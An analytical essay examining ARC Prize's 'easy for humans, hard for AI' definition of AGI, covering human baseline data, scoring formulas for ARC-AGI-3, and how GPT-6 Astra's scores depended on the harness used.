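This reply works only if the definition covers physical tasks. It does if read literally, because all three of ARC Prize's wordings cover tasks of any kind. On that reading, a system that couldn't carry a cup of tea upstairs wouldn't be AGI, however good it was at games.

Most of the rival definitions avoid this. Morris and colleagues treat physical abilities as a bonus. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of 16 human abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The full list includes touch, smell and control of movement. But OpenAI's charter makes no exception for physical work, so a system that works only on a computer would have to do enough office work to make up for all the physical work it can't do, such as cooking and construction.

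Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then including them isn't a bias.

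Hawking's case shows that a mind can be general without being able to move, but not that moving well requires no intelligence. Packing a suitcase takes judgement about shapes and order as well as a pair of hands, and a person who couldn't move could still explain how to do it.

A fair test would separate intelligence from hardware by having a person and an AI system control the same robot, with the same cameras and controls. If the person can fold a shirt this way and the AI system can't, the AI system is the cause of the failure. If neither can, the robot is the cause, and the task isn't easy for people under those conditions either.

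Artificial Analysis announced a test in November 2026 that could serve as a starting point. Language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then does the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The test is closer to ARC-AGI-3 than to GDPval-AA because the model has to apply what it learned in practice to new scenes. If people were also scored on steering the same simulated robot, the test could measure part of the gap between people and models too.

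ARC Prize could instead limit its claim to tasks done on a screen. The claim would then match its benchmarks and would not depend on better robots. But it would exclude physical work such as cooking and building, and so lose much of the reason to think that closing the gap between humans and AI would matter outside a laboratory. Keeping physical tasks gives ARC Prize a better answer to people who care about work, though its grids and games then cover an even smaller part of what it says AGI requires.

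## Which people, and how easy

To apply ARC Prize's claim, someone has to decide which tasks are easy for people, even if the claim covers only puzzles on a screen and not physical tasks such as folding shirts. Under a looser standard of "easy", more tasks count as easy for people but hard for AI, so it takes longer until none remain. ARC Prize has paid hundreds of people to try its puzzles and games, and it reports that people can solve 100 per cent of its two newer benchmarks. That is true of people as a group, but the average tester failed about four in ten of the puzzles and more than half of the public games.

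### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

The human score for ARC-AGI-1 on ARC Prize's leaderboard comes from one person. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people tried the 100 hidden puzzles, scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together solved every puzzle. A critical blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, found no further information about the two and assumes they weren't a random sample. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* lists the lack of reliable human data among ARC-AGI-1's limitations.

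In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Most participants got five random puzzles from the public sets, with three attempts at each. On the 400 evaluation puzzles, which are harder than the training ones, the average success rate was 64.2 per cent. A third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out early, so the true average could be anywhere from 55.9 to 68.9 per cent, depending on how they would have done.

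Yet 395 of the 400 puzzles were each solved by at least one person, even though only about ten people tried each puzzle. LeGris and colleagues therefore separate performance, meaning how well a paid internet worker typically does, from competence, meaning whether any human can solve the puzzle. Better pay or a different group of people could change performance without changing competence.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize put the 64.2 per cent next to an average of 60 per cent on the new benchmark, and said the new puzzles kept "the same relative ease for humans". According to a note under the table, all scores allow two attempts, but the 64.2 per cent allowed three. With two attempts, the online workers averaged 60.2 per cent, almost identical to the average on ARC-AGI-2. The similar averages don't show that the benchmarks are equally hard, because different people took them under different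 conditions.

Time is another possible measure of ease, but the published figures conflict. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates 30 seconds for an old puzzle and 300 for a new one, a tenfold increase. But the online workers spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the old evaluation puzzles, including time spent filling in the grid. LeGris and colleagues still found about 90 seconds of thinking when they counted only pauses of at least five seconds on the way to a correct answer. *ARC-AGI-2* reports an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds, for the new puzzles. The new puzzles may well take longer, but these measurements don't support a factor of ten.

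### Five averages for one benchmark

ARC Prize ran its own tests for ARC-AGI-2, mostly in San Diego, with 407 people. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. These sessions have produced at least five different averages.

| Average | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 62% | Attempts on all 1,848 candidate test grids, including rejected ones |
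| 66% | Attempts on test grids after ARC Prize had selected the tasks |
| 75% | The same results, grouped by task |
| 60% | The human average in ARC Prize's launch table |
| 53% or less | A critic's estimate for the 120 tasks on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems |

Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66 per cent. That figure almost certainly comes from the second row. It is a share of attempts, not an average of people's scores, and a task can contain more than one test grid. The figure also seems to include the public training tasks, many of which ARC Prize put in that set because most people solved them easily. According to the note under the launch table, the 60 per cent figure refers to the harder set used for ranking AI systems.

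The 53 per cent comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which estimates from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of those 120 tasks. Nine or ten people tried each task, so the average success rate was at most 53 per cent.

All of these averages probably understate what the testers could have done. *ARC-AGI-2* counts any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a tester who skipped a puzzle after a brief look was counted as failing it. Testers also had a financial reason to skip because, as the critic points out, someone who has 90 minutes and is paid $5 per solved task earns the most by quickly abandoning the hard ones.

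In December 2024 Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's post about o3 that "a smart human would still be able to score over 95%" on the coming benchmark without training. This is compatible with an average of 60 per cent, because a smart human isn't an average one, but the published results don't confirm it. Participants saw random selections from a large pool, and the critic knows of nobody who has scored 100 per cent on the 120 ranking tasks. The leaderboard's human scores of 98 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 and 100 per cent for ARC-AGI-2 aren't comparable. The first is one person's score, while the second means that for every task ARC Prize found at least two people who could solve it.

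### What "solved by two people" lets in

ARC Prize kept a task for ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task. *ARC-AGI-2* adds that two testers completed each task in the evaluation sets. Similarly, ARC-AGI-3 requires that at least two of about ten people finish every level of a game.

A task can pass this test even if most people would fail it. The following calculation is an illustration, not ARC Prize's. Suppose one person in five can solve a task, and ten randomly chosen people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, and the chance that exactly one person does is $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^9$, or about 27 per cent. So the chance that at least two people solve it is

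$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

The same formula gives the chance that an easier or harder task is admitted, and a similar one gives the chance if ARC Prize required eight out of ten people to solve it.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least 2 of 10 do | Chance that at least 8 of 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 62% | under 0.1% |
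| 50% | 99% | 5% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 93% |

Two people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong grid, so requiring two solvers is a good way to show that a task is possible and its answer correct, but a poor way to show that it is easy. The requirement may also admit tasks with several reasonable answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason it allows two attempts. The critic suggests that people may miss the intended answer to some of these puzzles through bad luck.

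The number of hard tasks that get into a benchmark also depends on how many the designers wrote. ARC Prize tested 1,417 tasks for its second benchmark. By the critic's reading of the chart, more than 300 had fewer than two solvers, so many others probably only just passed.

### Completion rates in the games

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize held sessions several times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. It recruited from the general public without selecting for special skills. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation told participants nothing about itself or AI testing. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game, and the testers ended it after 30 minutes at most.

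ARC Prize wanted to measure how people learn a game they have never seen. It already had data from people who played preview games online, but it couldn't be sure they were playing for the first time, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*. So it didn't use their results to set the standard for AI systems.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games, of which 135 games made it into the benchmark. ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. Adding them up gives 342 plays, of which 145, or 42 per cent, ended with the player finishing the game. These are some of the individual results:

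| Game | Players | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed to finish. The two-solver rule therefore admits tasks that most people fail, such as bp35. The failure rate is probably higher on the hidden games, which ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes those games as significantly harder for both people and AI.

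However, players can learn a game without finishing it. In bp35, ten of the 14 players got through at least six of the nine levels. Many players also gave up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although ARC Prize didn't prompt anyone to stop before 20 minutes. Some might have succeeded if they had kept trying. But ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through with little effort, which probably raised the completion rate.

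### Counting moves against a human baseline

ARC Prize scores an AI system's move count one level at a time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the system takes $a$, the current rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level a score of

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a system that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent. At 20 moves it scores 25 per cent, and at 100 moves it scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The 1 per cent score wouldn't occur on the official leaderboard, because *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline. In this example the limit is 50 moves, and finishing the level on the 50th would earn 4 per cent.

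A game's score is an average over its levels, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Extra credit for fast levels can't make up for unfinished ones. A system that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a system got no extra credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize left out the best player in case that result was a fluke. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach, so even the second-best result was partly luck. On 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize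 changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, which lets a player make up for one bad level. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

ARC Prize takes the median only of the players who completed the level, so the "median player" is not the median of everyone who tried it. If four people out of ten complete it, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. If two or three complete it, the baseline is the second-best player, as it was before the change. Two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games, so the new rule makes no difference on some of the hardest levels.

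### Complaints about the baseline

The Decoder warned that ARC Prize doesn't measure people and machines on the same scale. ARC Prize says that humans solve 100 per cent of the games because at least two people finished each one. The scores below 1 per cent that it reported for the leading models in March measure efficiency across all the games. Ordinary people wouldn't score 100 per cent on efficiency either. Someone who finished every level but took one and a half times as many moves as the baseline would score 44 per cent.

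The pseudonymous critic momom2 went further and called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis to get the result one wants. momom2 objected that the baseline varies a lot from game to game, that squaring penalises anything below human level "for no reason", and that the paper never gives the score an average person would get. momom2's rough guess from the paper's graphs was between 40 and 80 per cent.

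*ARC-AGI-3* defends ARC Prize's decision to square the ratio, arguing that a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that needed twice as many moves as a person, and so would barely separate nearly human play from much worse play. Another complaint is that the rule discourages exploration. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that every unguided move lowers the score quadratically. But the human players' exploratory moves also count towards the baseline, so the rule penalises a system only for exploring more than they did.

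Squaring did not create the gap of March 2026 either. Because ARC Prize stops systems at five times the baseline, a system that finishes a level scores at least 4 per cent on it under the current rule and would score at least 20 per cent under a plain ratio. Dropping the square could therefore multiply a score by five at most. The best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent, so a plain ratio would have given it no more than 2.5 per cent.

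A much stronger objection is that the average person's score is missing. ARC Prize makes a claim about what is easy for people, and a reader who sees "humans 100%" will assume that most people can do the tasks. According to The Decoder, Chollet's defence is that ordinary people can handle the games without instructions or tools, so an AGI should too. At least two ordinary people could finish each game, but in most of the public games the majority couldn't, or not in the time they were willing to spend.

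### Three yardsticks

ARC Prize's figures mix three standards: what an average person can do, what a skilled person can do, and what at least one person in a group can do.

| Yardstick | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% of public evaluation puzzles in two attempts | 60% in ARC Prize's launch table | 42% of plays end in a finished game |
| Skilled person | 97% and 98% of hidden puzzles | Over 95%, expected but not measured | Matching the baseline on every level scores 100% |
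| Anyone in a group | 99% of public evaluation puzzles in three attempts | 100% | 100% |

The choice of people to compare with can change the date when an AI system catches up. In December 2024, the preview of o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in its cheaper set-up and 88 per cent in its expensive one. Both scores beat the average person but fell short of the two skilled testers. A year later, *ARC Prize 2025* reported a system at 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That beat the average person if the correct average is 53 per cent, but not if it is 60. A later score of 85 per cent was above both averages but below the 95 per cent that Chollet expected of a smart human.

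An AI system can beat people's average score and still fail tasks that people find easy. Suppose everyone can solve the same 60 puzzles out of 100 and nobody can solve the other 40. An AI system that solved all 40 of the hard puzzles and 30 of the easy ones would score 70 per cent against people's 60, but it would fail the other 30 easy ones. The claim is about individual tasks, so a test of it has to sort tasks by whether people find them easy before anyone looks at the AI's score.

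The number of puzzles that count as easy for humans depends heavily on how many people must solve them. In the results from LeGris and colleagues, 395 of the 400 evaluation puzzles are easy if at least one tester has to solve each, but only 22 are if every tester has to. They also compared people with a 2024 system that had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. With two attempts each, at least one person solved 225 puzzles that the system failed. Under the stricter standard, at most 22 puzzles could have been easy for humans and hard for that system.

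The number of easy games also depends on how many people have to finish them. All 25 public games count as easy if two people must finish, ten if half the players must, and only r11l if eight players in ten must.

Chollet's wording, "easy for regular humans", fits the standard of what most people can do, which also avoids denying general intelligence to individual people. Under the two-solver rule, a system could fall short of AGI because it failed a game that 12 out of 14 people also failed. A stricter rule would leave few complete games to test, but ARC Prize could instead treat each level as a separate task and keep the levels that nearly everyone completes. This would preserve much of the benchmark and make "easy for humans" a fair description of it.

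## What happened each time an ARC benchmark was solved

ARC Prize has gone through the same cycle three times. It released a benchmark that people could solve and AI systems could not, developers built systems that could solve it, and ARC Prize looked for something else that AI systems couldn't do.

| Benchmark | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | Harder grid puzzles |
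| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | Over 90% (July 2026) | Games without instructions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% (launch announcement) | 62.7% and 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Still being planned |

The first benchmark lasted about five years, the second about 16 months and the third a little over five months.

### The price of the last few puzzles

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 on 100 hidden puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent, at about $26 and 1.3 minutes per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 per cent, at about $4,560 and 13.8 minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize has revised these cost estimates twice, most recently using the prices of a later model.

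On those estimates, the expensive set-up solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. So the gap between people and AI was nearly closed if "hard for AI" ignores cost, but still very large if AI has to solve each puzzle for what a person was paid.

OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for that purpose, but it hadn't tested a version without the training, so it couldn't tell how much difference the training made. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and one that ARC Prize tested that spring scored only 53 per cent.

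Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs and fetched whichever one matched the prompt, while o3 could combine its stored knowledge into a new program for a new puzzle. He suspected it did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, but said this was speculation.

The benchmark was also weaker than it looked. By then, combining a large group of ARC contest programs that used little computing power was enough to solve 81 per cent of the contest's private puzzles. Part of the gap between humans and AI on these puzzles had therefore closed without a system as impressive as o3.

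ARC Prize had been working on the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, since 2022. Chollet predicted that the preview version of o3 might score under 30 per cent on it, even with a lot of computing. The released version scored 3 per cent, though that doesn't directly test his prediction about the preview.

### Checking answers against the examples

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0 per cent and public reasoning systems scored in single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, a score ARC Prize (2025) published alongside its contest results.

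Some of the progress came from software around the models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq ran it in a loop of proposing a solution, getting feedback and revising the answer. This raised the score to 54 per cent and the cost to about $30 per puzzle.

Grid puzzles suit this method well. The system can check a proposed rule before it answers, because a correct rule must turn the left-hand grid of every example into the right-hand one. Few everyday tasks allow such an exact check. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argued that specialised systems like Poetiq's had turned abstraction into an optimisation problem.

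Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in early 2026, at about $14 per puzzle, and by July the best score was over 90 per cent.

ARC-AGI-2 was much further from solved under ARC Prize's contest rules, which limit computing and require open-source code. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger later combined that entry with a program with no neural network and reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). In late 2025 ARC Prize thought that better engineering could close most of the remaining gap in accuracy, but closing the gap in efficiency would take new ideas.

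By then ARC Prize also believed that training on similar public puzzles was helping models solve the grids. It had already decided to abandon the format and had been working on a different kind of benchmark since at least December 2024. In the third benchmark, players have to explore a game and work out its goal themselves.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC Prize's launch post for the games, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave frontier AI a score of 0.26 per cent. Two newer models did not do meaningfully better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures cited that spring in ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

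On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between requests and how its context is managed. Memory is especially important in a game because the model has to make a long series of moves, using what it learned from earlier ones.

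The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes, and it carries forward only the ones it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra with several settings for how much reasoning it should do. These are the four highest:

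| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves and so made fewer requests. But the harness mattered far more than the reasoning setting. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

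The headline of that article goes too far. A harness that only helps a model remember can't work out the rules of a game, so the model must have done that. But the two scores do rule out a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, because Sol got its score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but these figures don't show what Sol would have scored with the other one.

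The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is about what an AI system can do, since a system includes its memory. People also keep their train of thought between moves.

OpenAI's headline score of 99.9 per cent also drew some suspicion. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent, and that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score. This particular change may have a simple explanation, because ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort. OpenAI advertised the higher score, but either would have saturated the benchmark.

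### Fewer moves than people

Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96 per cent of the levels, and Live Science reports that it took 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average. These figures can't cover every level in the Standard runs, because a system that beat the median on 96 per cent of levels would score about 90 per cent or more under ARC Prize's rule. The comparison must either come from the Provider Adapter runs or leave out the levels that Astra didn't finish.

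In OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is fair if efficiency means moves, but much less clear if it includes energy or money. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, while Astra's cheapest run in the table cost $17,332. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model's price covers much more than electricity and a run covers many more games than one person plays, but the gap is too large for those reasons to explain all of it.

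ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a central hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. That looks a lot like working out how the game operates, which is what the benchmark was supposed to test.

### Whether AGI had arrived

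Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed people to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived but, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), gave no definition.

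ARC Prize disagreed, although it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It cited the benchmark's narrow format and closed-ended goals, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) was more positive than his reputation might suggest. He called the system impressive and was delighted by its symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, which nobody outside OpenAI knew. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access but sceptics had not.

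That complaint matters more for ARC Prize's definition than for most others. If AGI arrives when nobody can find a task that's easy for humans but that the system fails, people need access to the system to look for one. By launch day, only OpenAI and its chosen testers had been able to look. The sufficiency half of the claim couldn't have been satisfied that day, whatever Astra could do, because hardly anyone had started searching.

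The result was clearer for the necessity half, where one easy task that Astra failed was enough to rule it out as AGI. Rasheed and colleagues reported that same month that Astra was worse than people at counting objects in pictures, so it was not AGI by the observational definition.

Models also trailed people on DiG-bench, a set of games in which players have to discover useful things that nobody has told them. In August, shortly before Astra came out, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 469* that models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on one of the harder tiers, whereas individual people had managed 100 per cent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed that AI would match people by the middle of 2027. These results don't show that Astra would fail, but they suggest that DiG-bench is a good place to look for a remaining gap, since OpenAI had less reason to prepare for it than for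 ARC-AGI-3.

In December 2024 Chollet said that o3 wasn't AGI because it failed easy tasks, and ARC Prize published examples. Oddly, ARC Prize's reasons for not calling Astra AGI in September 2026 were instead about the limits of the benchmark. Those are good reasons, but they would apply equally to a system that could do everything people find easy.

### General ability or preparation

Closing the gap with humans on a benchmark is good evidence of general ability only if developers couldn't have done it by preparing for that kind of task. On ARC-AGI-1, they clearly could. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in two attempts. The online workers tested by LeGris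 and colleagues averaged about 60 per cent on the same puzzles, also in two attempts.

A program that can do nothing but grid puzzles can beat the average person at ARC-AGI-1. It solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, so most of its skill evidently depended on how closely the test resembled its training.

CompressARC, a tiny network that won a prize from ARC Prize in 2025, solves about 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set without practising on other puzzles. It starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. By Chollet's standard, its result may be more impressive than the other program's 76 per cent because it learned so much from so little data, a difference that can't be seen from the scores alone.

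A harness can also contain its builders' preparation for a particular game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 per cent on a known game, but the model scored 0 per cent with the same harness on an unfamiliar game. The high score therefore reflects the builders' work more than the model's ability.

The Provider Adapter is different because, as ARC Prize describes it, it manages memory and contains nothing about any particular game. Astra succeeded with it on almost the whole hidden set, so its result is the best evidence of general learning in the three rounds. The result still isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have trained Astra on a huge number of similar games. Marcus noted that outsiders know little about how the system works, so they can't tell how new the games were to it.

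### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another way to look for general ability is to check how a model reached its answer. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues have done this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that are each about one simple concept and are meant to be easy for people. Their 2025 study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the ability to run Python code.

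The researchers asked for the rule as well as the finished grid, and sorted the rules by hand as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or wrong. In an invented task, the intended rule is to keep the highest shape and delete the others. If the highest shape is red in every example, "keep the red shape" fits just as well. A solver using that rule will draw the right grid only if the highest shape in the test is also red.

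When the models received the puzzles as numbers, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and relied more on surface features. Counting correct grids would therefore overstate how well these models understood the puzzles. With pictures, the count could instead understate their understanding, because the models sometimes found the right rule but failed to draw the grid correctly.

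This is a useful warning about the first two benchmarks, which score only the finished grid, but it applies less to ARC-AGI-3. There, a player with the wrong rule is likely to get stuck when a later level changes the situation, and later levels count for more of the score. Astra's notes also describe how the games work. The study's models are from 2025, and a similar study of Astra on new puzzles would tell us more than another score on the old ones.

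The best available evidence on whether Astra's ability extends beyond ARC's games is mixed. Astra solved 74 per cent of the browser puzzles that Ding and colleagues published in November, while people solved 94 per cent. A system that had only learned to play ARC's games would have scored far lower, but Astra still can't do everything that people find easy.

Leading models went from about 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 to below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months. Such a drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had learned nothing except grid puzzles, because ARC Prize wanted tasks that AI systems would fail and tested ARC-AGI-3's games on them during development. Tasks written without checking how AI systems did on them would give a fairer measure of how far their abilities extend.

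### Moving the goalposts

People who have seen AI systems solve three benchmarks, and heard each time that this isn't AGI, may suspect ARC Prize of changing its standard for AGI. The foundation is partly responsible for this suspicion because it put "AGI" in the names of its tests. Semafor also reported in April that, according to the foundation, ARC-AGI-3 would serve as a warning when true AGI arrived. Five months later a model nearly saturated the benchmark, and the foundation said that AGI had not arrived.

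The reply to the charge of moving the goalposts is that the standard for AGI was having no tasks left that are easy for humans and hard for AI, not solving any particular benchmark. Chollet published this criterion in December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 was public, and announced in the same post that a third benchmark was on the way. Under this criterion, it makes sense to look for more such tasks each time a benchmark is solved.

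This is a good answer as far as the tests are concerned, but ARC Prize could give it again after every later benchmark is solved. It has never said what result would make it concede that AGI has arrived, so a developer can't tell whether it is searching honestly or refusing to accept the outcome. Promising to publish the tasks that a system still fails, or to admit that there aren't any, would largely answer the complaint.

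ARC Prize would also be moving the goalposts if it changed what counts as an easy task, and its plans for the next benchmark come close to that.

### What comes after the games

ARC Prize said in its post about Astra that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge expects ARC-AGI-4 no earlier than the first quarter of 2027.

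Hardly anyone can improve an AI system, and most people never make a notable discovery, so neither subject is obviously easy for regular people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", but humans are capable of this in the sense that they are capable of heart surgery, which only a few people can do. If the new benchmark required rare talent, an AI system's failure would count against AGI having arrived under Kamradt's wording but not under Chollet's.

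ARC Prize could avoid this by testing ordinary innovation. Children make up new games with whatever is lying around, and most adults can find a use for a broken umbrella. Such tasks would fit the definition well. But they would be much harder to score, because a computer can check whether a grid is correct but not whether a new game is fun.

Timing is another problem. ARC Prize had started work on its third benchmark by December 2024 and released it in March 2026, so building it took at least 15 months. Astra nearly saturated it in a little over five. If The Algorithmic Bridge is right about the date, ARC Prize will have gone at least four months without a benchmark of its own that is still hard for the best system. During that time, it could look as if no tasks easy for humans and hard for AI remain, just because good tests take a long time to make.

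Ordinary users may find the next task that is easy for humans and hard for AI before ARC Prize does. In late November, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgement, based partly on other users' complaints, and people misunderstand instructions too. But most people can tell what a colleague means by a simple request, and it would be worth measuring how often the model can't.
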